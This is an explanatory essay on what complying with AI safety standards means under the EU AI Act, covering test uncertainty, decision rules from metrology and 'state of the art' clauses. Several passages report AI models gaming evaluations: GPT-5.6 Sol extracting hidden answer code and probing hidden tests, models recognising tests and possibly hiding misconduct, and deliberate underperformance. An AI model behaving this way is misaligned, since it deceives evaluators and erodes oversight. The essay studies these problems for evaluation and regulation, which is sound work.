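# What complying with an AI safety standard means while the standard is still changing

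## How a safety duty becomes a pass or a fail

An AI safety standard is a written specification of what an AI system or its developer must do, or of how someone must test it. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law gives it effect. In European product law for goods such as machinery and medical devices, legislators set broad requirements and standards committees supply the detail. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, takes the same approach. But many AI standards are unfinished, and the tests behind them are often unreliable. Some of the legal duties already apply, so a developer may have to comply before anyone has settled what compliance involves.

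Compliance means meeting a legal duty, and conformity means meeting a standard. A developer that follows a standard may still not comply with the law, because the standard may cover only part of what the law requires. A developer may also satisfy the law by a method of its own, without following the standard.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish international AI standards, often jointly. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, are mainly responsible for writing the standards meant to support the AI Act, as Pouget and Zuhdi explain in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (2024). In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Developers also write their own specifications, called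 safety frameworks, which state which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Pouget and Zuhdi found in March 2024 that the ISO, IEC and NIST documents on risk management all required organisations to decide what risk they would accept but gave no meaningful guidance on how to decide.

None of these texts binds a company on its own. A law can give a European standard a "presumption of conformity", so that authorities assume a company following it meets the duties it covers. A law can also require a company to follow its own safety framework. Companies can also voluntarily sign a code of practice and use it to demonstrate compliance. Such codes matter for the most capable models because the standards the European Commission requested from CEN and CENELEC do not deal with those models directly. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from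 the Commission's research service, notes that the request covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education or medical devices, and leaves out the duties on general-purpose models.

Officials who might have supplied the detail themselves lacked the knowledge to do so. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US AI Safety Institute, said in December 2024 that policymakers found it difficult to recommend safeguards as best practice when "we don't actually know which ones work and which ones don't". *AI safety is hard to steer with science in flux* (Dastin, Li and Hu, 2024) reports her examples that users could easily get past a model's guard rails with tricks known as jailbreaks, and that people could tamper with the digital watermarks on AI-generated images too easily for authorities to devise guidance on them. Her institute was working with its foreign counterparts on safety tests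 that several countries could use, but the lack of knowledge persists in 2026.

### One duty in five steps

A company might have a legal duty to keep the risk of cyber misuse of its model acceptable. Judging whether it has done so takes four steps, each of which leaves something undecided: turning the duty into a specification, turning the specification into a test, running the test to produce evidence, and reaching a verdict on the evidence.

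Article 55 of the AI Act places the legal duty on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the European market. The duty applies from 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the article as four obligations: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The summary doesn't specify how far a provider must reduce a risk.

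Who owes the duty can also change. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on safety worked on the assumption that 5 to 15 providers would owe these duties. But in a statement accompanying *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of their text, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or use other criteria. Such a change could release a company from the duty even if its model stayed the same.

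A provider can find the specification in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Every signatory has to consider "cyber offence", which the chapter defines as risks from enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. The definition includes "significantly" lowering the barriers for malicious actors but puts no number on "significantly", so the provider has to supply the numbers. It defines measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It then explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin for things such as capability gains after the assessment and attackers who get around the safeguards.

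Suppose a provider builds fifty simulated company networks and decides that the risk is acceptable as long as its model can break into fewer than ten of them unaided. To leave a margin, it treats eight break-ins as the limit in practice. The Code prescribes none of these numbers. A competitor could build harder networks or set a limit of twenty, and would have to justify its choice in the same way.

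The provider must make that choice before release. Under the European Commission's Code, it must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It can revise the framework later, and sometimes must. Once a model is on the market, the provider must reassess the framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. It must log each update with a version number, the date and the reasons.

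The next step is testing, for which signatories agree to use evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". They may use question sets, simulated tasks, attacks on the model by testers, or studies of how much the model helps people perform a harmful task. The appendix on evaluations, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, adds three criteria. Results should be as accurate as possible within the test setting (internal validity), a fair guide to behaviour outside it (external validity), and reproducible by other researchers. Testers must also draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could.

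All of this is sensible, but it still leaves our provider with many decisions, such as how many attempts the model gets at each network, which hacking tools it may use, and for how long. Stricter limits produce a lower score. Pouget and Zuhdi describe a more detailed specification, which the Commission wrote for medical tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. It sets the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts should run them, which measurements to record, and the thresholds a product must exceed. Even a cyber test with that much detail would have some error, and testers would have to revise it as attackers' methods improved.

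The provider then puts its evidence in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under the Commission's Code, the report contains a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. It also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that outsiders can interpret the scores for themselves.

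How much evidence is enough remains a matter of judgement. The Code requires more detail for larger risks and lets smaller companies provide less. Signatories normally also need independent evaluators, but a provider that searches early and finds nobody qualified may go ahead without them if it accounts for the extra uncertainty. The evidence can also become out of date, since monitoring after release may reveal an ability that the original tests missed.

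The provider and the AI Office reach separate verdicts at different times. Before release, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable, and the European Commission's Code allows it to proceed only if it decides that it is. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting the model, and then assess the risks again. The AI Office makes its own assessment of whether the provider has complied with the Act, and the Code states that adherence to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Our provider could therefore score seven break-ins, stay within its limit, document everything, and still face an AI Office that considers the limit too generous. Signatories must also read the chapter in accordance with any guidance the AI Office issues, so new guidance can change the verdict on an old score. CSET expects signatories to have greater legal certainty than providers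 that prove compliance in other ways, which seems right, but it doesn't mean that signatories can be certain they comply.

### Three questions inside "compliance uncertainty"

Companies that complain of compliance uncertainty may be unsure what the text requires, whether the facts meet it, or which text applies on a given date. These doubts are worth separating because what resolves one often doesn't help with another.

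Whether a limit of ten break-ins counts as "acceptable" depends on what the law means by that word, so running the test more times will not settle it. Guidance from the AI Office, a court ruling, or an amendment that puts a number in the law might settle it.

Even if everyone accepts the limit and the model scores seven, they may disagree about whether it would have scored twelve with better tools. That is a question of fact, so more testing would help settle it and another legal opinion would not. In practice, questions of fact and questions of definition can be hard to tell apart. For example, two evaluators may disagree about a model's score because they define "broken in" differently, and only one of them counts a model that stole a password but took no data. They could settle this by writing a clearer definition.

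Even when the wording and the facts are clear, it can be unclear which version of a standard applies. Our provider might test a model in March under a framework with a limit of eight, lower the limit to five in May, and release the same model in June. A score of seven would pass under the March version but fail under the May one. Laws change too. In 2024 the Joint Research Centre gave August 2026 as the start of the duties on high-risk systems. The EU then amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026 and published in the Official Journal on 24 July. A company preparing for August had about a week to work out from the published amendment which duties would bind it. A transitional clause helps by stating which version governs which products.

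### Process and performance, rules and open standards

Some of this uncertainty depends on how legislators write the duty. They can write a process duty, which requires a company to run a procedure, such as risk management, whatever the result, or a performance duty, which requires it to reach a stated result by any means it chooses.

A process duty is usually easier to check, because an inspector can confirm from records that a company ran its evaluations. But a company can run every required procedure and still release a dangerous model. A performance duty targets the outcome people care about, but someone has to measure that outcome. Pouget and Zuhdi say many AI standards emphasize governance procedures because rigorous methods for verifying the safety of machine-learning systems were still evolving. The Joint Research Centre argued that standards should contain clear requirements on both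 processes and outcomes, but conceded that prescribing accuracy measures and thresholds might not be possible for every high-risk system.

The cyber duty has the form of a performance duty, because the provider may release the model only if the risk is acceptable. But the provider also writes the test for "acceptable", so the checks an outsider can readily make are in large part about whether it followed the procedure.

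Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards, using "standard" in a different sense. A rule fixes the content of a duty in advance, as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour does, while a standard in the lawyers' sense leaves the content for later, as when the law requires a reasonable speed and a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. From here on, "open standard" means the lawyers' kind, and "standard" alone means a written specification, which can consist of precise rules, open standards or both.

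The two distinctions are independent of each other. The table's example of a precise performance duty is the medical-test specification that Pouget and Zuhdi describe, and the other examples come from the European Commission's Code.

| | Precise rule | Open standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Process duty** | Give the AI Office access to the framework within five business days of confirming it | Carry out "appropriate" monitoring after release |
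| **Performance duty** | A diagnostic test must exceed a stated threshold | Systemic risks must be "acceptable" |

The classic economic treatment is Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Rules typically take more effort to create, because somebody has to decide beforehand what they require. Open standards tend to take more effort to use, because each person deciding how to act, and each court later reviewing what they did, has to work out what the words mean.

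A little algebra shows what this implies when a technology keeps changing. (The formula is a simplification of Kaplow's comparison and does not come from his article.) Let W be the cost of writing a rule and w the smaller cost of writing an open standard. Let d be the extra cost of applying the open standard in each case, n the number of cases, and k the number of times someone has to write the rule, counting the original. If the wording of the open standard can stay as it is, the rule is cheaper overall when

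n × d > k × W − w.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a precise rule costs W = 100 to write, open wording costs w = 10, and the rule saves d = 5 per case. If the rule lasts, it recovers its extra writing cost after 18 cases. If officials have to write it three times over the same period, that takes 58 cases. With only 5 to 15 providers under the duty, the number of cases may stay low for some time, which favours open wording. If the duty covers hundreds of models, a precise rule could become the better choice.

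This leaves out the harm that follows from bad decisions, which may well matter more than drafting costs. Kaplow's other main point, which bears on that harm, is that people are more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to their plans than with an open standard whose content is settled only after they act. But rules can prohibit too much or too little. A limit of ten break-ins would clear a model that fails on most office networks but is very good at attacking power grids. It would also block a model that succeeds only because the simulated networks were unrealistically weak.

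Kaplow also distinguishes how detailed a law is from when it gets its content. A long document can still be imprecise. The safety chapter of the Code, for example, contains ten commitments and four appendices but leaves each provider to decide how much cyber risk is acceptable.

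## What a test result can and cannot prove

Suppose the provider in the cyber example lets its model attack each of the fifty simulated networks once, and the model breaks into seven. The provider's limit is ten, so the model seems to pass, but it might have broken into four or eleven of another fifty networks of the same kind. Somebody has to decide how much of this uncertainty to tolerate and whether the developer or the public should bear it.

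### From a measured value to a verdict

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a standard method for deciding whether an item meets a requirement. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology and known as JCGM 106, sets out this method for items that have one measurable property and a limit on it, such as waste water that may contain no more than 10 nanograms of mercury per litre. Nobody can observe the true concentration. A laboratory has only its reading and an estimate of how far such readings tend to be from the true value, so any statement that the water conforms is an inference with some probability of being wrong.

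Call the upper limit T, the measured value y, and the standard uncertainty u, which is the standard deviation of the plausible true values. If those values follow a bell curve, and nobody knew much about the item beforehand, the probability that it conforms is

Φ((T − y) / u).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve below a given point. A reading exactly at the limit gives 50%, a reading one standard uncertainty below it gives 84%, and a reading 1.64 standard uncertainties below it gives 95%.

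For seven break-ins out of fifty, the standard uncertainty u is the square root of 50 × 0.14 × 0.86, or about 2.45. The score is 1.22 standard uncertainties below the limit of ten, and the probability that the model's long-run average is under ten in fifty is about 89%. Whether 89% is good enough depends on the decision rule, which is fixed in advance and defines how to turn an uncertain measurement into a pass or a fail.

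The simplest rule is to accept every reading within the limit. OIML calls this simple acceptance or "shared risk", because both sides bear the risk of a wrong verdict. Close to the limit, a verdict has up to a 50% chance of being wrong, so the parties usually also agree on a maximum uncertainty. Inspectors of measuring instruments, for instance, have used the rule only when twice the standard uncertainty is at most a third of the maximum error allowed for the instrument.

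Other rules use a guard band, which is a gap between the legal limit and the limit that testers apply to their readings. In guarded acceptance, the testers' limit is stricter than the legal one, so the producer bears the risk from measurement uncertainty, and some items that conform will fail. With a guard band of 2u, the default in ISO 14253-1, an accepted item has at most a 2.3% chance of breaking the legal limit.

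In guarded rejection, the testers' limit is looser than the legal one, so an item fails only when the evidence against it is strong. The public therefore bears the risk when a result is uncertain. In OIML's example, police use a radar gun with a standard uncertainty of 2% to enforce a limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should wait for a reading of about 107 km/h before issuing a ticket.

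Our provider set its working limit at eight break-ins, a guard band of two below the limit of ten. A score of exactly eight would give it only about 78% confidence that the true figure is under ten. For 95% confidence, it would need a score of six or lower. A margin of two is therefore too small to cover measurement error alone, and the EU's code expects the margin to cover other things as well. OIML treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of mistakes. In safety law, that decision seems to belong to legislators or regulators rather than to the people running the test.

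### GPT-5.6 Sol and an invented limit

The method is harder to apply to a real AI measurement. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published the results of its attempt to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then works out the length of task that the model completes half the time.

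METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had run with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. On others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. Because Sol cheated so often, the measured horizon depends heavily on how METR counts those runs.

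A law could prohibit the release of any model with a time horizon above 16 hours, a limit invented here only to show the arithmetic.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Probability of being under 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | about 74% |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | about 19% |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given | no basis for a calculation |

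The last column is not METR's. It applies OIML's formula to the logarithms of the hours, because METR's intervals stretch much further above the estimates than below them. A 95% interval on a bell curve spans 3.92 standard deviations, so on the first reading u is (ln 40 − ln 5) / 3.92, or about 0.530. Then

(ln 16 − ln 11.3) / 0.530 ≈ 0.656, and Φ(0.656) ≈ 0.74.

Under shared risk, Sol passes on the first reading and fails on the second. If the law instead required 95% confidence that a model is under the limit, then with the first reading's uncertainty the measured horizon could be at most about 6.7 hours, and Sol would fail at 11.3 hours. If the authority had to be 95% confident that a model was over the limit before prohibiting its release, it would need a reading of at least about 38 hours, so it could not prohibit Sol's release. Between 6.7 and 38 hours, neither side can prove its case,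 and the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

These figures are rough because the intervals are lopsided even on a log scale, and the calculation treats METR's confidence interval as if it described the probable values of the true horizon. Calculating u from only the side of each interval that faces the limit changes the 74% to about 71% and the 6.7 hours to about 5.5, so the first reading holds up fairly well. But the 19% drops to about 4%. That difference could decide a case, because the authority could be 96% confident that Sol had broken the limit if the figure were 4%, but could not reach 95% if it were 19%.

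The choice between the rows of the table matters more than any of this, and neither a guard band nor more runs would settle it. More runs would only narrow each interval, without showing which one to use. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the law is about the ability to complete long tasks, since a model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the work. If the law is about what a model might do unsupervised, breaking the rules of a test looks more like evidence of danger, and counting it as failure makes the model appear safer. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. A legislator could choose one of these methods in advance, but METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks influence how often a model cheats, so the rule would have to fix those too.

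METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust, but it still concluded that Sol did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. OIML would call this prior information. Its guide lets a laboratory use what it already knows about similar items when it estimates the probability that the item being tested conforms. The formula above is only the special case in which the laboratory starts out knowing very little. METR's conclusion therefore seems reasonable to me, but it is harder for an outsider to check than whether a number is within a limit.

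Uncertainty does not always affect the verdict. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes (just under six hours). The model would break the invented limit only if its true horizon were about six times the estimate, so a fairly crude test would be enough to show that the model complies.

### Noise, effort and scaffolding

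The formula accounts only for the errors included in u. OIML's guide assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant systematic error it recognises, meaning errors that shift all the readings in the same direction. This is a strong assumption for AI evaluations.

Sampling noise, which does go into u, is the easiest error to handle. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with biology tasks. Their interval for the "uplift", the factor by which AI access multiplied success, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. A factor of one means no effect, so the result is compatible with AI reducing success by about a quarter or more than doubling it. It does not prove that the models gave no help.

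Suppose a regulator prohibited models that at least double a novice's chance of success. The middle of the interval, on a log scale, is about 1.4, and the same approximation as before gives a probability of about 87% that the true factor is below two. Raising that to 95% would take a little over twice as many participants, if the estimate stayed the same. A developer can therefore reduce this kind of doubt by paying for a larger trial, but that also takes time, and this trial had tested models from mid-2025.

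More participants would not fix a badly run trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several ways AI trials can go wrong: people in the control group may use a model without permission, teammates may pass on what they learned from a model, and the developer may update the model halfway through. It also proposes a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. The word "uplift" is also confusing because some organisations use it for any improvement in human performance and others only for help with harmful tasks.

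Under-elicitation means the testers got less out of a model than someone else could have. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. With the official test software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves when the record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them, the score rose to 38.3%.

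OpenAI ran that comparison itself and had an interest in the higher score. Under a legal limit on a dangerous capability, a developer would instead benefit if nobody found the better settings. The EU's code expects testers to match the efforts of real attackers, but testers may not have the time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology capabilities, got four of the five business days it had agreed on for testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

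Elicitation also makes test evidence one-sided. A model that breaks into a network without cheating can break into that network, but one that fails might have succeeded with different tools or more time. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that a model has a capability than a low score is that it lacks one.

Scaffolding is the software that connects a model to a task, for example by storing its notes or passing it tools. Testers can get very different scores from different scaffolds even if they make no mistakes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with a standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that uses the memory features OpenAI designed for its models. With the standard scaffold, the score varied between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on the reasoning effort the testers selected. With the memory features, it never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning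 effort set to "none".

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, publishes both scores because the standard scaffold allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other shows what a model can do with its developer's own features. People easily mix the two up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, TNW included, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard scaffold. Under a legal limit of, say, 80% on this benchmark, Astra would pass on one scaffold and fail on the other. If the law is meant to stop misuse, the higher score is probably the relevant one, as long as potential misusers have access to the same features.

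### Faulty tasks

A benchmark score can also be wrong because the benchmark's questions are faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, each with automatic tests that decide whether a model's solution works. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 older problems and removing the bad ones, but it missed some. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of its models often failed to solve. They found material faults in 59.4% of those problems.

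That share applies only to problems picked for their difficulty, not to the whole benchmark. It does mean that about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, had serious faults. The best models scored 80.9% at the time, so faulty problems could account for most of their remaining failures. One problem's tests required a specific function name that the problem never mentioned, so a correct solution with any other name failed.

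OpenAI also found errors that raise scores. Every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of the original solutions or problem texts from memory, which suggests that the models had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. These errors don't reliably cancel out the ones that lower scores, particularly when models have seen different amounts of the leaked material.

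OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two reviews of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found faults in 200 tasks (27.4%), and human engineers found faults in 249 (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

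Models had by then reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If 27.4% of the tasks are faulty, only 72.6% are sound, so a model with that score must have passed some faulty tasks. Some faulty tests are too strict and reject correct work, which makes a model look less capable than it is and therefore safer under a capability limit. Others check too little and accept incomplete work. This was the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the AI review, so it is hard to tell whether scores are too high or too low overall.

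OpenAI uses coding benchmark results in decisions under its own safety framework, and it acknowledges that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

### Whether the test measures the risk

A test can have sound questions, plenty of data and a good scaffold and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability people care about. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against using measures that are easy to score, such as speed, when the question is whether a person has become more capable. If construct validity is weak, a trial can show higher scores without showing greater capability.

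METR's time horizon measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete half the time. A law might use it as a stand-in for the risk that AI systems begin to automate their own development. But a model that finishes long coding tasks half the time may be poor at choosing research questions, or too unreliable to leave alone for a week. It might also be more dangerous than its horizon suggests, if the people using it can check its work and discard the failures. The measurement provides no way to convert hours into a probability of harm. Proxy tests for autonomy were also part of the 2026 dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

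Sometimes people learn what a score means only after a model has achieved it. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than people to solve its games. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize calls this a milestone but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks. A law that had defined general intelligence as a high score on this benchmark would now apply to Astra anyway.

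External validity, whether a result holds outside the test, is also difficult because most AI models operate as part of a larger system. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts when equipment will fail. The danger depends on how operators interpret the prediction, how false alarms affect their trust, and how maintenance schedules change. The paper concludes that no general standard can set performance thresholds that make sense in every sector, since an error rate tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. It proposes that general standards describe the methods and leave the thresholds to each sector.

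I know of no agreed way to account for weak validity in the uncertainty u. A laboratory can estimate noise by repeating the test, but if the test measures the wrong ability, repeating it only measures that ability more precisely. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test.

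### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is in a test. METR observed substantial "situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. NPR quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam as saying that evaluators are losing the ability to test models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. Neither METR nor Selsam says how often this awareness changes a model's behaviour, so their accounts cannot be used to correct a test score.

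A model's ability to notice that it is being tested may be the most serious source of error in tests of behaviour, such as whether a model lies or exceeds its instructions. If a model behaves well whenever it notices a test, a thousand runs will produce a narrow confidence interval around a misleadingly good result. Tests of capability are somewhat less exposed, because a model would have to underperform on purpose to distort the result.

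METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated openly. OpenAI had detected incidents within the company and shared them, which suggests that it would also notice worse tendencies. If a future model showed much less misconduct, METR could become more concerned, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result could then mean either that a model is safe or that it hides its misconduct well. METR thinks that evaluators cannot tell these apart with a traditional evaluation before release, and that they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

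The tests still have some value. Mallen thinks there is pretty strong evidence that current AI systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. If he is right, today's models are more likely to cheat on a test to get a good score than to deceive their testers as part of a larger plan. But his judgement is about current models, and a legal standard would also have to work for future ones.

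### What metrology has and AI evaluation lacks

Measurements in every industry contain error. Drivers must obey speed limits even though radar guns are imprecise, and uncertainty in test results should not excuse AI developers from complying with a safety standard either.

I think the objection is right about sampling noise. Decision rules exist to handle it, and a developer whose model is far below a limit, as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below the invented one, has no good excuse. But metrologists can usually find out how large their errors are, and three things help them do so.

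Testing laboratories have reference materials, which are samples whose true value they already know. OIML describes a laboratory that tests farm animals for nandrolone, a banned steroid that also occurs naturally in some of them. The limit is 2.00 micrograms per litre. The laboratory adds a known amount of the steroid to ten clean samples, measures them, and finds that its readings vary by 0.20 with no significant bias. From this it calculates that a reading of 2.37 or more is suspect with 95% confidence. To do the same for time horizons, METR would need several models already known to have a horizon of 16 hours, and there are none. Researchers could build a rough substitute by planting an ability in a model and seeing whether testers discover it, but a planted ability might be much easier or harder to find than one that emerged in ordinary training.

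Laboratories can also measure the same sample independently and compare their results. Bisconti and Galisai point out that standardisation assumes methods stable enough for independent parties to get consistent results, and that AI undermines this assumption because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. The two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro come close to such a comparison, and their counts of faulty tasks differed by 49. They disagreed about the questions themselves, before any model had answered them. AI evaluation also has few laboratories to compare. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

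Metrologists' third and probably most important advantage is that they mostly measure quantities that stay the same whoever measures them. OIML's guide applies only to a property with an "essentially unique true value", such as the length of a steel block. A model's time horizon changes with the scaffold, the reasoning effort and the treatment of cheating, so it isn't clear what true value a better test would approach. Tests also become less informative as models improve or learn the answers.

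Bisconti and Galisai propose a partial remedy. They would define reproducibility as the stability of a measured property under controlled variation, rather than as identical outputs. A laboratory would fix the software versions and random settings for a first measurement, change the conditions in specified ways, and report how much the results vary between runs and between types of hardware. The provider would supply a test environment in which others could repeat the work. For Sol, this would mean measuring the time horizon of one version on one scaffold, with cheating counted as failure, instead of "the model's time horizon". That quantity is much closer to having a single true value, so OIML's formula would be better justified. However, it describes the model under conditions that a person trying to misuse it has no reason to follow.

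## Duties that refer to the state of the art

AI tests go out of date quickly, so legislators often tie a duty to the "state of the art", meaning the current level of knowledge or practice, rather than to a named test. If researchers then find a better way to test whether a model can break into computer networks, the duty becomes stricter without an amendment. Lawyers call such a phrase a dynamic reference. A static reference points to one dated document, and its content stays the same until legislators change it.

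Like any open standard, a state-of-the-art clause leaves its content for a regulator or a court to settle later. Suppose the provider in the cyber example tests its model on fifty simulated networks in March, and in May a university publishes a much more realistic set. The provider releases the model in June based on the March results. Whether it met the state of the art depends on questions the phrase itself leaves open. Its competitors may all still use the simpler kind of network, so it matters whose practice counts. It also matters whether the relevant date is that of the test or the release, and whether a provider may decline a better test because it costs ten times as much.

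### The Kalkar decision

German lawyers have argued about such phrases for decades, and the classic decision on them is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). In December 1972 officials granted a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder nuclear reactor at Kalkar. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant took every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. A higher administrative court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

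The judges described three phrases that parliament can choose from. The table lists them from least to most demanding for the operator, and the authority's job also gets harder with each one. The last column applies each phrase to the university's new test.

| Phrase in the law | What the authority has to find out | When a provider must use the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules of technology | What most practitioners accept | Once most testers in the field accept it |
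| State of the art | What the most advanced methods can do, even if few people use them | Once experts can show that it works, even if competitors ignore it |
| State of science and technology | What current scientific knowledge shows to be necessary | As soon as leading research shows that older tests miss dangerous abilities |

An authority can apply the first phrase fairly easily, because it only has to find out what most practitioners think. But practitioners take time to adopt new methods, so the law lags behind the technology. Referring to the state of the art avoids that delay but makes the facts harder to establish.

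The Atomic Energy Act used the strictest phrase. The court added that the authority must refuse a licence if the necessary precaution is not yet technically possible. In AI, the best available test may still be a poor one. A provider can satisfy a state-of-the-art clause by running that test, but under the strictest phrase it might have to wait until a good test exists.

The court accepted that all three phrases leave a gap in the law that authorities and judges have to fill case by case. It upheld the clause anyway, mainly for the sake of safety. Rigid rules would hold back technical development and the protection of people living near the plant, because the required precautions would stop improving once parliament wrote them down. The court called the open wording a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". It tolerated some legal uncertainty, at least where parliament would otherwise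 have to adopt impractical rules or none at all.

Parliament itself still had to make the fundamental decision whether to permit nuclear energy, and the constitution may oblige it to reconsider if unforeseen developments call that decision into question. Within limits, Parliament could let the executive decide how much risk was acceptable. A licence requires the probability of an accident to be as low as possible, and lower where the harm would be worse, but it does not require absolute certainty that no accident will ever happen.

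The reasoning applies quite well to AI, because a precise rule about AI tests would probably be out of date within a year or two. The comparison is weaker on timing. The German authority applied the clause before construction, so the operator could get an answer before spending most of the money. General-purpose models need no licence in the EU, so a provider may learn the regulator's view only after release.

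### One phrase in three EU texts

EU courts usually interpret terms in EU law independently of national law, so the German levels don't bind them. But the levels help show that the EU's AI rules use "state of the art" in more than one sense.

Article 8 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to meet the Act's technical requirements, taking into account the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. That seems close to the lowest German level, because a method that only two laboratories use is not generally acknowledged. The European Union's July 2026 amendment postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company designing such a system has to guess what most experts will accept by then.

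The Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets a stricter standard, closer to the top German level. It defines the state of the art as the "forefront of relevant research, governance and technology", as quoted in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026), a policy memo on how to apply the phrase. The Future Society's 2026 summary of the memo cites two measures that use the phrase. Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art model evaluations, and Measure 3.3 requires state-of-the-art risk modelling, which means working out how a model's abilities could lead to harm.

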